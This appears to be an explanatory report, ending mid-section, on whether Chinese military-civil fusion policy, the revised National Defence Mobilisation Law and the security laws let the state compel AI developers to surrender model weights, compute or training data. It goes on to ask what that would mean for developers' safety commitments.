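# Can China compel its AI developers to hand over models, compute or training data, and what would that mean for AI safety commitments?

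## Does China have a military-civil fusion law?

China has no single military-civil fusion law. Military-civil fusion (军民融合) is a Communist Party strategy to join civilian and military technology, industry and infrastructure so that progress on one side strengthens the other. Ministries, provinces and the armed forces carry it out through many separate laws, regulations, investment funds, procurement rules and Party instructions.

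The policy bears on AI safety because private companies train many of China's most capable AI models. These companies can promise to test a model for dangerous capabilities before release and to restrict access to its weights, the numbers learned in training that let anyone who has them run and alter the model. If the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, can make a company hand over the weights, the company can keep such a promise only until the PLA demands them. Whether the PLA or any other arm of the state has that power depends on the wording of particular laws and on how officials use them.

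### From integration to fusion

Every generation of Party leaders has promoted some version of military-civil fusion, according to Air University, the US Air Force's centre for military education. It was called civil-military integration under Hu Jintao, who led the Party until 2012. *Legal Analysis of the PRC's Defense Industry in Recent Years* (Yang, 2021) dates the switch to "fusion" to his successor, Xi Jinping. Integration had stalled by then. *The Competitive Challenge of Military-Civil Fusion* (Kania, 2023), testimony to a commission of the US Congress, lists the recurrent problems: weak coordination at the top, a defence industry that let in few newcomers, and too little sharing of resources.

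In March 2015 Xi announced that fusion would become a "national strategy", and the Politburo, the Party's inner leadership, ratified the decision a year later, according to *Chairman Xi Remakes the PLA*, a volume from the US National Defense University. In 2016 the Party's Central Committee, the State Council (China's cabinet) and the Central Military Commission (which commands the PLA) issued a joint opinion on combining economic and defence construction. In January 2017 the Politburo created a central commission for fusion, chaired by Xi, and the provinces set up their own. The Party wrote the strategy into its charter that October. The authorities reportedly issued a fuller outline of the strategy in 2018, but Kania notes that they have not published all of it.

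The phrase then disappeared from public use. Martinson (2026) finds in *The Staged Death of China's Military-Civil Fusion* that Xi seems to have last used it in public in 2019. By 2020 the Trump administration was citing fusion as grounds for barring some Chinese students and researchers and for restricting investment in companies that support the PLA. Chinese firms also began avoiding the term. The Wire China (2024) found listed companies obscuring the name of a state fund that invests in technology with both civilian and military uses.

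Officials now speak of an "integrated national strategic system and capabilities". Xi first used the phrase in 2017 at a meeting of the fusion commission, and mentioned it alongside fusion in his report to the Party Congress that autumn (War on the Rocks). In *National Strategic Integration*, Cheung (2023) counted fewer than 20 mentions a year on average in major state media and on the defence ministry's website up to 2021, then 127 in the first nine months of 2023. The increase followed a speech that March in which Xi pressed the idea on military delegates, reported in China Daily's *Build up strategic capabilities, Xi says* (2023).

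Cheung regards the newer programme as a larger successor to a policy that Beijing had shelved, while Martinson thinks Beijing never shelved it. Their views are closer than this suggests, because Cheung cites a PLA scholar who says the same fusion commission is in charge of the new system. Martinson adds that the Party charter kept the fusion strategy after its 2022 revision, that Shandong province's fusion office was still operating in 2025, and that a joint laboratory with the navy's submarine academy in Qingdao removed "fusion" from its name but continued its work. This is good evidence that the policy survives, but much weaker evidence about what a fusion office can order a private AI company to do, because most of the cases concern state institutes that already work with the PLA.

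### The bill that never came

China once planned a Military-Civil Fusion Development Law (军民融合发展法). It was in the top category of the 2018–2023 legislative plan of the NPC Standing Committee, the permanent body of the national legislature, which passes most laws. NPC Observer's bill tracker, *Legislation* (2023), shows that nobody ever submitted it for deliberation. The committee's next five-year plan, released on 7 September 2023, listed 130 projects and did not include it.

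NPC Observer (2023) guessed at the reason. The leadership may have decided that a dedicated law would attract too much foreign attention, and chosen to cover the subject in several other laws, such as a planned space law. Or the project may continue under a catch-all clause on "national defense and military development", where it is harder to see.

A law's absence from a plan also doesn't prove much. The Party's central leadership must approve the plans, but they are guidelines that the legislature adjusts as it goes (NPC Observer, 2023). The NPC Standing Committee's *全国人大常委会２０２６年度立法工作计划* (2026), this year's legislative plan, again lists no fusion law, although two other projects that disappeared in 2023, on Antarctic activities and urban real estate, are back. The plan doesn't name the National Defence Mobilisation Law either, yet the committee passed a revision of that law in August, with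 provisions on taking civilian resources (China Daily, *China revises defense mobilization law to boost security, modernize capabilities*, 2026).

As of December 2026, China has not passed a military-civil fusion law, though a bill could still appear at short notice. A secret law is not a serious possibility, because Chinese statutes must be publicly promulgated to take effect. The Party can, however, keep its own strategy papers secret.

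### The 15th Five-Year Plan

The legislature approved the outline of the plan for 2026–2030 on 12 March 2026, the same day on which, as Xinhua's *China adopts law on national development planning* (2026) reported, it passed a law on how the state makes such plans. Martinson searched the outline for "military-civil fusion" and found no mention. The substance is there all the same. In the official text, the NPC Standing Committee's *中华人民共和国国民经济和社会发展第十五个五年规划纲要* (2026), chapter 56 carries the newer phrase as its title and sets out these aims, among others:

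- a "green channel" that brings the results of frontier civilian research into military use;
- common technical standards for military and civilian products;
- major infrastructure that fully meets defence requirements;
- faster growth of mobilisation capacity, on the principle that military and civilian, peacetime and wartime, form one whole;
- shared development and use of important facilities and general-purpose equipment.

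Even the word "fusion" still appears, in a line about the "efficient fusion" of new productive forces with new combat power. Chapter 55, on the armed forces, adds unmanned and intelligent combat units and greater military use of data.

The main discussion of AI is in chapter 12, under three headings: computing power, models and algorithms, and data. The chapter's wording is civilian, but some of its projects would make resources easier for any branch of government to find. Planners want nationwide monitoring and dispatch of computing capacity and a single ledger of the country's data resources, but they propose nothing comparable for model weights.

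None of this is an order to companies. According to its preamble, the outline is meant to state the nation's strategic intent, set the government's priorities and guide everyone else's conduct. Regions and departments must draw up concrete measures, and central budget money goes first to the plan's major tasks. A developer that ignored chapter 56 would miss out on contracts and funds, but the outline sets no penalty for refusing to share a model.

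### How Party policy becomes binding

Party policy is not part of the formal hierarchy of Chinese law, but it guides legislation. The new planning law shows the usual path. In *关于《中华人民共和国国家发展规划法（草案）》的说明*, the official explanation of the bill, Li Hongzhong (2026) told the legislature that successive Party meetings had called for a stronger planning system and that the Party centre had explicitly asked for a statute. The legislature then passed one. The Party also adopted military-civil fusion as a strategy, but a comprehensive statute never followed.

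In the ranking Yang describes, the constitution comes first, then statutes, then the State Council's administrative regulations, which outrank local regulations and the rules that ministries and local governments issue. A city's fusion scheme therefore cannot override a statute that protects a company's property or data. Military law is a separate branch, and the Central Military Commission's regulations apply only within the armed forces. A PLA rule on acquiring AI binds procurement officers but does not by itself bind a software company. The military needs a statute, a civilian authority or a contract to bind the company.

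The state could also act through the Party. The five-year outline provides for more Party organisations inside private companies, and a Party secretary's spoken request requires no legal basis and may leave no written record.

Courts offer a developer limited protection. Under the Administrative Litigation Law, a company can sue over a particular official act, including a decision to requisition its property or the compensation it receives. The same law bars suits over acts of state in national defence and foreign affairs, as well as direct suits against regulations and rules. Courts also cannot strike down statutes. A bill to amend the litigation law was withdrawn from the legislature in 2023.

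The legislature is mainly responsible for checking lower-level rules against the constitution and statutes, and its 2026 plan calls for firmer correction of rules that fail. But the plan also requires legislators to refer major questions to the Party centre, so this review is more a way for the leadership to discipline ministries and provinces than a check on the leadership. Timing also matters for an AI developer, because a court that rules a year later can award money for idle servers but can't undo the copying of a file.

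### Three assets and four routes

A model's weights are a file, so the state can take a copy and leave the developer's own in place. The developer may then lose all control over who runs the model and for what purpose, even if it loses no business.

Compute, meaning the chips, servers and data centres that train and run models, is like ordinary property in that the developer cannot use a server while the army is using it at full capacity, and the army can later return it. It often belongs to a cloud provider rather than the developer. Training data can be copied as easily as model weights, but much of it comes from other people, whose privacy, copyright or contracts may make it harder to hand over.

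A state can obtain models, compute or training data through purchase, disclosure to a regulator, an order to assist, or seizure. The table gives examples of what each could look like.

| Route | Weights | Compute | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase | A licence, or a copy installed on military servers | Rented capacity | A licensed or custom-made dataset |
| Regulatory disclosure | Test access to the model, or the file itself | Reports on capacity and customers | Samples, or a description of sources |
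| Compelled assistance | An order to copy the file or adapt the model | An order to run a given job | An order to search or extract records |
| Seizure | Taking the file, with nothing meaningful to return | Taking over servers for a time or for good | Taking copies or storage devices |

A seller can decline, at least formally, and a sale leaves a contract. In disclosure, the developer gives material to a civilian regulator for a civilian purpose, and the significance depends on who sees it next. Under an order to assist, the developer keeps its property but its staff must help, possibly under a duty of silence. Seizure is the most visible of the four routes and normally carries a claim to compensation. The PLA needs none of these routes to get an open-weight model, because anyone may download the weights, but it still needs compute to run it.

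### Obligation or incentive

American officials have asserted a general obligation most bluntly. Vice-President Mike Pence said in October 2019 that companies in China, including foreign ones, "must share their technologies with the Chinese military". Three months later, Secretary of State Mike Pompeo repeated the claim and added that the duty applied under penalty of law. Martinson quotes both men and also writes that fusion requires companies to support military development. He doesn't cite a statute that creates this duty, and neither do Pence and Pompeo in the passages he quotes.

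Kania takes nearly the opposite view. She accepts that the Party-state could coerce a company into giving up technology, but thinks this is "unlikely to be a systemic or scalable solution", and expects only a limited share of technology companies to work with the PLA in the near term. She mostly finds efforts to attract companies, through a procurement website that the PLA opened in 2015, prize competitions for unmanned vehicles, and a fund that reportedly raised about 30 billion yuan ($4.4 billion) in its first round in 2016. She also cautions that announced sums may exceed the money actually invested, and that propaganda about fusion can overstate results.

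These efforts to win companies over would make little sense if every company already had to deliver on request. But that argument is weaker for AI models. An army that wants engineers to spend years on a new system needs their goodwill, which orders rarely produce, while getting a finished weights file takes only one order and one copy. Compulsion could therefore be useless as industrial policy but adequate for obtaining a particular model, at least until the model goes out of date.

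Deciding between the two views requires first checking whether any legal provision in force in peacetime covers software or data, specifies who may demand it, and punishes refusal. If the only provisions with such powers depend on mobilisation or a specific investigation, Pence and Pompeo overstated the law. Contract records are less helpful, because competitive tenders and market prices show that the PLA buys from companies but can't rule out that someone also gives them orders.

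The most telling evidence would be a record of what happened to a Chinese AI company after it refused the military. If such companies lose a contract but stay in business, Kania is right about practice. If they lose their licences or their founders, the lack of a statute matters much less.

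## What can the state take from an AI developer under the defence mobilisation law?

Once China orders national defence mobilisation, which legally allows the government to use civilian people, firms and property for military purposes, officials can take an AI developer's servers and put its engineers to work for the army. Whether they can also take model weights and datasets as property is debatable, but the law gives them other ways to obtain both. In peacetime, the law mostly entitles officials to know what a company has.

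The NPC Standing Committee passed the revised National Defence Mobilisation Law (国防动员法) on 28 August 2026, with effect from 1 October. It replaces the 2010 text and has 82 articles, two more than the committee's April draft. Legislators added one article on emerging fields of technology and one on deferring call-ups, so articles in the later chapters moved up by two numbers, with the draft's article 58, for example, becoming article 60.

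### Who can order mobilisation, and over what

Mobilisation doesn't require a war. Article 2 of the adopted law defines it as the measures the state takes against threats to sovereignty, unity, territorial integrity, security and development interests. The measures should allow a quick switch between peace and war and turn economic and social strength into defence strength. This text of the law comes from *《中华人民共和国国防动员法》自2026年10月1日起施行* (2026), published by 党建网, a website under the Party's Propaganda Department.

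Article 13 sets out the ordinary procedure. When those interests are under threat, the State Council and the Central Military Commission make a proposal, the Standing Committee decides on general or partial mobilisation, and the president issues the order. The State Council and the Commission then carry it out.

Article 14 also lets these two bodies act before the Standing Committee votes, if a threat is direct and requires an immediate response. They may take any necessary measure in the law, and report to the committee at the same time. The article sets no deadline for the committee to approve or end the measures. A developer could object that the draft's requisition clause applies only after the state has "decided" on mobilisation, and that it has not done so until the committee votes. The objection looks weak, because article 14 makes all the law's measures available in an emergency.

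Under the revised law's ordinary procedure, in which the NPC Standing Committee votes first, any threat is enough to justify mobilisation. The threat must be direct only if the State Council and the military commission want to act before that vote. The Institute for the Study of War (ISW), a US think tank, misses this distinction when it reads the revision as tying the law's use to a "direct threat". ISW also reads the revision as probably allowing China to invoke the law short of war, which is right but hardly new. The NPC Standing Committee's 2010 text also required only a threat, and *China's National Defense Mobilization System* (Thorne, 2024), testimony to a commission of the US Congress, already described a system for "war and non-war emergencies".

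The term "development interests" is new in this law, which doesn't define it. 愛傳媒's *大陸國防動員法16年來首次大修* (2026), a Taiwanese comparison of the old and new texts, takes it to include overseas interests, economic development and the security of technology supply chains, and says the addition brings the law into line with the National Defence Law. That law, the general statute on the armed forces and defence, has listed development interests among the grounds for mobilisation since its revision in December 2020, so for more than five years the two statutes gave different grounds for mobilisation.

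Read literally, the phrase could cover a foreign embargo on AI chips, but that would be an extraordinary use of it. The Standing Committee has not announced a mobilisation since the law first took effect in July 2010, and mobilising over a trade dispute would disrupt the economy that the leadership wanted to protect. Samantha Hoffman's *Draft Law Would Exploit Tech for National Mobilization* cites a Chinese commentator who asked in March 2026 whether the state could keep mobilising people, materials, money and technology in a long war without setting off systemic economic and social risks.

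### What a developer owes in peacetime

Article 10 requires organisations and citizens to complete mobilisation preparations in peacetime "in accordance with law". The later chapters determine what that means for a company.

The duty that applies to most companies is to answer surveys of mobilisation potential. Article 26 makes these surveys part of the government's statistical system and requires them to be updated continuously. Anyone who receives one must supply the required material truthfully, completely and on time. Xu Kui, a professor at the PLA's National Defence University, pointed out in *China National Defence News* (2026) that this duty on respondents is new. A mobilisation office could use a survey to find out how many AI chips a company has, where they are and who knows how to run them. It could reasonably ask what models the company has trained. But the surveys collect statistics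 about resources, so an office probably couldn't use one to demand a copy of a model's weights.

The inventory still makes later requisition faster. An office that already has a list of the large clusters in its city can send out requisition orders within hours of a mobilisation. *Lianhe Zaobao* (2026), a Singapore newspaper, described the revised system as one in which the authorities know their resources in peacetime and convert them quickly in war.

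Article 7 has alarmed foreign readers most. Under it, the state will set up a data-service system suited to mobilisation, collect and use "in accordance with law" data closely related to mobilisation, and keep those data secure. The April draft mentioned only the system, and legislators added collection, use and security together at a later stage. Datenna's *What to know about China's 2026 National Defense Mobilization Law* (2026), a briefing from a firm that sells research on Chinese companies' defence ties, argues that the article explicitly authorises the state to collect such data from any Chinese entity and that no "meaningful legal firewall" remains between civilian companies and the military's data requirements.

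The article doesn't go that far, because it names no agency that may make a demand and puts no duty on companies. The phrase "in accordance with law" also refers officials to other statutes, such as the intelligence and data laws, for the power to make demands. Datenna may still be right about how the law will develop, because officials told China Daily that they would now work on supporting regulations. A regulation under article 7 could specify the agency, the types of data and a delivery deadline, which would matter more to a developer than the article itself.

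Chapter 4 covers construction projects and "important products" closely related to defence. Planning officials and departments of the Central Military Commission draw up a catalogue of them, which the State Council and the commission approve. The military then states its requirements for each item, and civilian authorities consult the military before they approve a project or a product's final design. The maker has to build to defence standards, but should use civilian standards where those are good enough. Investors in listed items receive policy support.

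The law doesn't specify what is in the catalogue. A large data centre is an obvious candidate, and a general-purpose AI model is a possible one. Listing a product would allow the military to influence how it works, for instance by requiring a model to be able to run on particular domestic hardware. Listing wouldn't by itself entitle the military to a copy.

Article 47 requires firms that have taken on military research, production or maintenance tasks to keep the equipment, materials, technology, data and software that those tasks need. They must also set up technical teams and hold regular drills. Hoffman, writing about the draft law, noted that it added data and software to an older duty to stockpile. She concludes that AI developers are "directly accountable" to wartime mobilisation planning, and that a model like Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July, is a "mobilizable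 asset". She also concludes that firms should regard the requirement for dual use as permanent.

This description is fair for a developer with a military contract but too strong for one without. The duty in article 47 falls on firms that have a task, while under article 48 the state is to "encourage and support" others to join through the market. The law does not specify whether a company may refuse a task. A firm that has one must hold its reserve ready, but the software it stores remains on its own machines until mobilisation or a contract requires otherwise.

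Article 66 of the NPC Standing Committee's April draft provides the only route to taking property in peacetime. It allows the PLA, the armed police and the militia to requisition civilian resources for exercises and training, under rules set by the State Council and the Central Military Commission. This could cover an exercise that tested how the army would use commercial computing power. The article leaves the details to those rules, so a company would need to look there for the limits on duration and payment.

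None of these provisions creates a general peacetime duty to hand over AI. The survey rules name who receives the information and set a penalty, but they cover only information about resources. Article 7 covers data but gives no one the power to demand them. The reserve duty covers software and data and carries a penalty, but it applies to firms that already work for the military and requires them only to be ready.

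### What mobilisation adds

Under article 49, firms with military production tasks must deliver on schedule once the state orders mobilisation. Their suppliers of energy, equipment, materials, components, technology, data and software must put military needs first. If a drone manufacturer with such tasks licenses a vision model from an AI company, the AI company must serve the manufacturer before its other customers.

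Another paragraph of the same article may reach further. It requires State Council departments to organise "relevant units" to support military producers with technology, personnel and other help. Neither "relevant" nor "support" is defined. A ministry could name an AI developer that had never sold anything to the army and ask it to adapt its model for a missile factory. Under article 78 of the April draft, officials who fail to arrange this support after mobilisation face discipline, so they would have a personal reason to press for it. The draft has no specific penalty for a company that declines, though a catch-all in article 77 covers "other" violations of the law.

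Under draft articles 55 to 57, governments at county level and above can also assign citizens to "defence service", which means supporting military operations, dealing with war damage or helping to keep public order. Men are liable from 18 to 60 and women from 18 to 55, with exemptions for illness, pregnancy and some kinds of work, such as teaching in compulsory education. The age limits don't apply to specialists the state needs for particular tasks. An engineer on defence service must follow orders and keep secrets, and the employer must cooperate. People who support combat operations serve under military command.

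For AI, this may be the law's most practical power. Weights are of little use to an army that can't serve the model efficiently or adapt it to new tasks, and the people who trained the model are best able to do both.

Article 60 requires companies in certain industries to form and train specialist teams in peacetime for defence service. Datenna calls the article alarming for its breadth. It covers industries including transport, telecommunications, cybersecurity, energy, medicine and the news media. AI development isn't listed, but cloud providers may be covered because Chinese rules treat many of their services as telecommunications. The duties could therefore apply to a company that rents compute to an AI developer, but not to the developer itself.

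The authorities can also take "special measures". Draft article 71 lets them place whole sectors under control, including telecommunications, information networks and energy, impose special working arrangements inside companies, and take any other measure that is needed. Hoffman notes that radio communications are new to the list. The draft does not define control of an information network. It could plausibly let officials decide which jobs a data centre runs, or shut down a public chatbot, while the company still owns everything. The State Council and the Central Military Commission decide on these measures, and the bodies that carry them out must keep to the authorised area and period. According to Datenna, the adopted law also requires special measures to be necessary, reasonable and timely.

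### Requisition and expropriation

In a requisition, the government takes something, uses it and gives it back. Expropriation permanently transfers ownership to the state. The 2010 law and the April 2026 draft provided only for requisition of civilian resources, but the title of chapter 10 in the adopted law mentions both requisition and expropriation.

Under the draft, requisition becomes available after mobilisation, when reserves can't meet the need in time. A military unit submits a request to a county-level or higher government rather than taking property directly. That government organises the requisition, registers what it takes and issues a receipt. If the army needs the property altered, the government arranges this with the military authorities. Afterwards the government must return the property in working order. Homes and household necessities are exempt, as is what care institutions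 need for the people they look after.

Local officials describe the adopted law in much the same way. In November a Nanjing district's mobilisation office began a lecture tour on it, and company heads attended the first session. According to the *Yangtse Evening Post* (2026), the office explained that the government can expropriate or requisition vehicles, sites, equipment and other resources if reserves run short after mobilisation, and repeated the exemptions and the promise of return and compensation.

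Several foreign accounts present expropriation as the main escalation. Domino Theory's *New Law Prepares Chinese Society for Wartime Crisis* lists it among the changes that give China more power to seize private property. ISW writes that the government may now expropriate "instead of" requisitioning, and infers that this gives the state more permanent control over what it seizes. But the title of chapter 10 shows that the law keeps requisitioning alongside expropriation.

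Article 51 of the National Defence Law, as revised in 2020, already lets the state expropriate or requisition equipment and facilities, vehicles, premises and "other property" for mobilisation, with fair and reasonable compensation. The mobilisation law now matches this power. How the change affects companies depends on the detailed rules for expropriation, since the National Defence Law sets out no procedure.

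Requisition is milder than expropriation because the state promises to return what it takes, but that promise means little for model weights, which the army can copy. Expropriation would harm a developer differently if the state claimed ownership of the model and barred the company from running or releasing it.

### Do servers, weights and datasets fit the wording?

Article 61 of the April draft defines civilian resources as facilities, equipment, premises and "other materials" that organisations or individuals own or use for production, services and daily life. The definition dates from 2010.

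Servers are equipment, and data centres are facilities or premises. The words "own or use" also cover rented machines, so the government can requisition them through either the cloud provider or the developer. A commercial training cluster plainly serves production. Li Weihai, who heads the national security school at China University of Political Science and Law, told *China National Defence News* that the revision extends mobilisation to data support, the scheduling of computing power and network protection. The draft doesn't mention computing power, but officials hardly need it to, because they can already take the machines.

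The law less clearly covers model weights. The Chinese for "other materials" is 其他物资, and 物资 ordinarily means physical supplies such as fuel, food or steel. The rest of the law supports a narrow reading. Articles 47 and 49 list "technology, data, software" separately from equipment and "materials" (材料, a different word), so the drafters named intangible things where they wanted to include them. They could have added software to the definition of civilian resources in April but did not. The procedure also fits physical things. A government can register a truck, alter it, return it and pay for damage, but most of these steps are meaningless for a copied file.

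The National Defence Law's term "other property" supports the opposite reading, because it is wider than "other materials", and a file with great commercial value is property in any ordinary sense. Datenna's and the Nanjing office's summaries of the adopted chapter both mention vehicles, which the National Defence Law lists but the April draft does not, so legislators may have moved the definition closer to the one in the National Defence Law. Neither summary mentions data or software. China's Civil Code doesn't settle the matter, because it leaves the protection of data to other laws and doesn't list data among movable or immovable things.

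A lawyer could therefore argue that chapter 10 doesn't extend to weights, and might well be right about the text. But the argument would give the company little protection in practice, because officials can requisition the servers on which the weights are stored. If the company has encrypted the weights, officials can assign the engineers who hold the keys to defence service. They can also have the company run the model for the army as "support" under article 49, without taking the weights. A court would be unlikely to interfere while the country is mobilised, because suits over acts of state are barred.

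Training data raise the same question about "materials", though Article 7 does at least name data. After mobilisation, Article 26 also allows the office of a mobilisation committee, with the committee's approval, to gather survey material itself if it is hard to get through the usual statistical channels. That could let the office directly collect a company's records of its data holdings, and perhaps parts of the data.

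The link to defence also varies with the dataset. Satellite images, road traffic records and recordings of regional dialects are easy to connect with military needs, but a collection of school essays is not. Under article 11, anyone who learns trade secrets or personal information through mobilisation work must keep them confidential. This duty protects users against leaks and resale, but it doesn't stop the army from training a model on their conversations.

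### Refusal and payment

A company that refuses a survey, a requisition or a defence-service task first gets an order to comply by a deadline. If it still refuses, draft article 77 lets the government force it to comply and fine it, but doesn't specify the size of the fine. The same penalties apply to a firm with military tasks that fails to keep its reserves, and to one that "refuses or deliberately delays military procurement".

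The procurement clause is better read as applying only to firms with production tasks after mobilisation. A penalty requires a duty that can be breached, and the draft gives only those firms a duty to fill military orders. But the clause isn't expressly limited to the period after mobilisation, so it could be read as a duty to sell to the army at any time. An official who wanted to put pressure on a reluctant supplier could quote it without the context.

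In wartime, managers can face prison as well as fines. Under China's Criminal Law, anyone who refuses military requisition or expropriation in wartime can be imprisoned for up to three years if the circumstances are serious. A separate wartime offence covers refusing or deliberately delaying orders for military supplies. The company is fined, and the people responsible can be imprisoned for up to five years, or longer if the consequences are grave. Because both offences apply only in wartime, a company that refused to comply with a mobilisation over "development interests", without any fighting, might face only the milder penalties.

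The draft also provides for discipline against officials who refuse to register property or issue receipts, fail to return it or pay compensation, or abuse their powers. Xu describes this as the law's basic balance, in which the state can assemble resources quickly but must respect strict limits on its power. The administration itself is mostly responsible for enforcing those limits.

Compensation has to be fair and reasonable, but draft article 65 ties it to items that are lost or beyond repair and to "direct economic losses". For servers, that might mean repairs and the owner's lost rent. A developer that loses three months of training time while competitors carry on has suffered a larger loss, but it is doubtful that "direct" losses include it. If the state copies a model's weights, officials could say that the company has lost nothing because it still has the file. Engineers on defence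 service keep their normal pay and benefits, but draft article 60 requires their employer to provide them, so the company would go on paying staff who were working for the army.

### How much did the revision change?

| Subject | 2010 law | April 2026 draft | Law in force since October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounds for mobilisation | Threats to sovereignty, unity, territorial integrity and security | Adds development interests | As in the draft |
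| Data for mobilisation | No separate article | A data-service system | Adds lawful collection and use, and data security |
| Emerging fields | No separate article | No separate article | Article 8: the state develops mobilisation forces in these fields |
| Reserves and priority supply | No mention of data or software | Adds data and software | As in the draft |
| Taking civilian resources | Requisition | Requisition | Requisition and expropriation |

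Article 8 is a single sentence that refers to emerging fields and also has the state promote advanced technology in mobilisation. Xu counts AI among these fields, together with the sea, space, cyberspace and biology. He calls the article a general legal basis for more detailed work to come. The article by itself imposes no obligations on a developer.

*Nowelizacja Ustawy o mobilizacji obronnej ChRL* (2026), an analysis from the Centre for Eastern Studies (OSW) in Warsaw, finds that the revision markedly increases the state's ability to mobilise resources quickly, including technology and data, but does not revolutionise the mobilisation system. It treats the revision as part of a long preparation for possible conflict with the United States and finds no sign that it belongs to plans for an attack in the near future. This fits the text better than the more dramatic readings. OSW's claim that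 the revision leaves state bodies with only a nominal role in decisions is less convincing. Article 17 puts the national mobilisation committee under the Party centre's "centralised and unified leadership", but the Standing Committee still decides on mobilisation and the State Council still helps to run it, and it is hard to show that either was more independent of the Party under the old text.

The official explanation is mainly administrative. According to Xu, the Party decided in 2019 to reform the mobilisation system, and in October 2021 the legislature suspended parts of the 2010 law so that the reform could go ahead. The revision makes the new division of work between military and civilian authorities permanent law. He also says that the old text had gaps on modern, "intelligentised" warfare. 中国日报网's *国防动员法修订草案 draft revision to the National Defense Mobilization Law* (2026), on China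 Daily's Chinese-language site, adds that many countries have laws of this kind. The United States does, in its Defense Production Act, but this doesn't answer the critics, who object to how broad the Chinese law is and how few checks there are on its use.

The revision has changed the law's wording more than an AI developer's legal position. Under the 2010 law, the army could already have a developer's servers requisitioned. The revision adds data and software to the clauses on military production and broadens the grounds for mobilisation. The biggest unknown is what the supporting regulations will require.

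### A developer with a cluster, an unreleased model and a user dataset

Suppose a private company in Nanjing trains models on 10,000 AI chips. It owns 6,000 of them and rents the rest from a cloud provider. It has finished a model but is withholding it because tests showed it could help an amateur carry out serious cyberattacks. The company also stores two years of conversations with its users. It has no military contracts.

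In an ordinary year, the city's mobilisation office sends an AI developer a survey, and the company must report its chips and, if the form asks, the specialists it employs. If an officer then asks for a copy of the company's new model, the mobilisation law does not require the company to agree. It can decline or offer to negotiate a contract. If it signs a contract that includes a military research task, it must keep the software and data for that task in reserve and take part in drills.

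Now suppose a crisis breaks out in the Taiwan Strait. The State Council and the Central Military Commission judge that the threat is direct, start mobilisation measures that night and report this to the Standing Committee. A PLA unit asks the city government for computing power. The city has no suitable reserve, so it requisitions all 10,000 chips and issues receipts to the company and the cloud provider. The company's training runs stop, and the company has no good legal argument against any of these steps.

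The unreleased model is stored on the same machines. The company points out that the receipt lists servers and that software isn't among the "materials" the government may take. The city doesn't dispute this, but it assigns twelve of the company's engineers to defence service and first orders them to load the model and remove the safeguards that make it refuse to plan cyberattacks. The company's reasons for withholding the model have no legal weight, because the draft's exemptions from requisition cover homes and care institutions and don't mention dangerous technology.

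The company can defend its user conversations better than its other assets. It can argue that they have no close connection with mobilisation and that article 7 gives nobody the right to demand them. The mobilisation office may reply that it needs to know which users work in ports or power stations. The outcome would then depend on the supporting regulations and other data laws, and the company could at least ask for a written legal basis before it gave access to the database.

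When the threat has passed, the authorities end the measures by the same procedure they used to order them. The city returns the servers, repairs any damage the army caused and assesses the direct losses. The engineers return to their jobs but must still keep secret what they did. The April draft has no rule on deleting copies, so the army could keep running the model after returning the servers.

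## Can security and intelligence agencies demand models or data in peacetime?

China's police and state security agencies can demand data from an AI developer without mobilisation if they need it to investigate a crime or protect national security. The legal definition of data is wide enough to cover model weights. Military intelligence units can also ask a company to help with their work. But no security statute lets the rest of the PLA take a model in peacetime just because it would be useful.

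"State security" means the Ministry of State Security and its local bureaus, a civilian service that spies abroad and hunts foreign spies at home. The ministry and the police get their powers over companies mainly from four laws, which cover intelligence, counter-espionage, cybersecurity and data security.

### The National Intelligence Law

The NPC Standing Committee passed the National Intelligence Law (国家情报法) in June 2017, and a 2018 amendment left the articles discussed here unchanged. Article 7 requires every organisation and citizen to support, assist and cooperate with national intelligence work "in accordance with law", and to keep secret what they learn about it (National People's Congress, *National Intelligence Law of the People's Republic*, 2017). Article 14, as summarised by Du and Yu (2020), lets intelligence agencies require any relevant organisation or citizen to give "necessary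 support, assistance or cooperation".

The agencies are state security and the intelligence branches of the police and armed forces. Their permitted purposes under Article 2 are broad and include informing major state decisions, guarding against national security risks and protecting the country's other major interests, such as sustainable economic development.

Article 14 sets no procedure, so an officer doesn't need a written order or a senior official's signature to ask for help. Article 16 does require officers to get approval and show identification before they enter restricted premises, question people or take files, materials and items. Article 17 also lets agencies requisition vehicles, communications equipment, sites and buildings, and install their own equipment where necessary. They must return the property afterwards, pay for its use and compensate for losses. An agency could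 use this article to take over a room in a data centre. It would have more trouble arguing that a cluster of AI chips is "communications equipment", and the article doesn't mention data or software.

Anyone who obstructs intelligence work faces a warning or up to 15 days' detention, or prosecution if the obstruction amounts to a crime. The law sets no fine for companies. Leaking state secrets connected with intelligence work carries the same penalties, so a developer that announced a request could expose its managers to them.

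### The Counter-Espionage Law

The legislature revised the Counter-Espionage Law (反间谍法) in April 2023. Only state security can use the law's main investigative powers, and the procedure is more detailed than in the intelligence law. Article 26 lets officers consult and acquire relevant documents, data, materials and articles, according to the official English text reproduced in China Daily's *Counterespionage Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023). The head of a state security organ at city level or above must approve the measure, and at least two officers must carry it out and show their papers. The company must cooperate, but officers may not take more than the task requires.

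Under Article 25, officers with the same level of approval may examine a company's electronic equipment, facilities and programs. If they find a danger to national security, they order the company to fix it, and they may seal or seize the equipment and programs if the company refuses or the danger remains. They have to lift the seal or return what they seized once the danger has gone. This power could stop a developer from running a model, but it isn't designed to give the state a model to use.

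The counter-espionage law has a narrower purpose than the intelligence law, but it covers more than its title suggests. Its definition of espionage includes illegally providing any data "related to national security or interests" to foreign organisations. Article 70 extends the relevant provisions to state security's work against other conduct that endangers national security. The Government of Canada's *China’s intelligence law and the country’s future intelligence competitions* notes that detailed rules issued in December 2017 under the earlier counter-espionage law counted "fabricating or distorting facts" as such conduct. Officials therefore have wide latitude to describe an inquiry as national security work.

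Article 11 is the best protection for a developer in any of these laws. It allows state security to use information from counter-espionage work only for that work, and requires it to keep trade secrets confidential. An officer who obtained a model under article 26 and passed it to a weapons laboratory would break the law.

Under article 59, a company that refuses to hand over data faces the fines in the Data Security Law. Anyone who deliberately obstructs state security officers can be detained for up to ten days and fined up to 30,000 yuan. Under article 8, anyone who assists the officers must keep the secrets of the work. State security can also bar Chinese citizens from leaving the country if it thinks they might harm national security or cause significant losses to national interests once abroad. An engineer who knows how to train a leading model could fit that description without having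 committed any offence.

### The Cybersecurity Law and the Data Security Law

Article 30 of China's amended Cybersecurity Law (网络安全法) requires network operators to provide "technical support and assistance" to police and state security agencies for lawful activities that protect national security or investigate crime, according to a translation by Georgetown University's CSET, *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2026). Older commentary cites this duty as article 28 because the amendments, which took effect on 1 January 2026, renumbered it. The Library of Congress' *China* (2026) describes these as the first changes to the law since its enactment in 2016.

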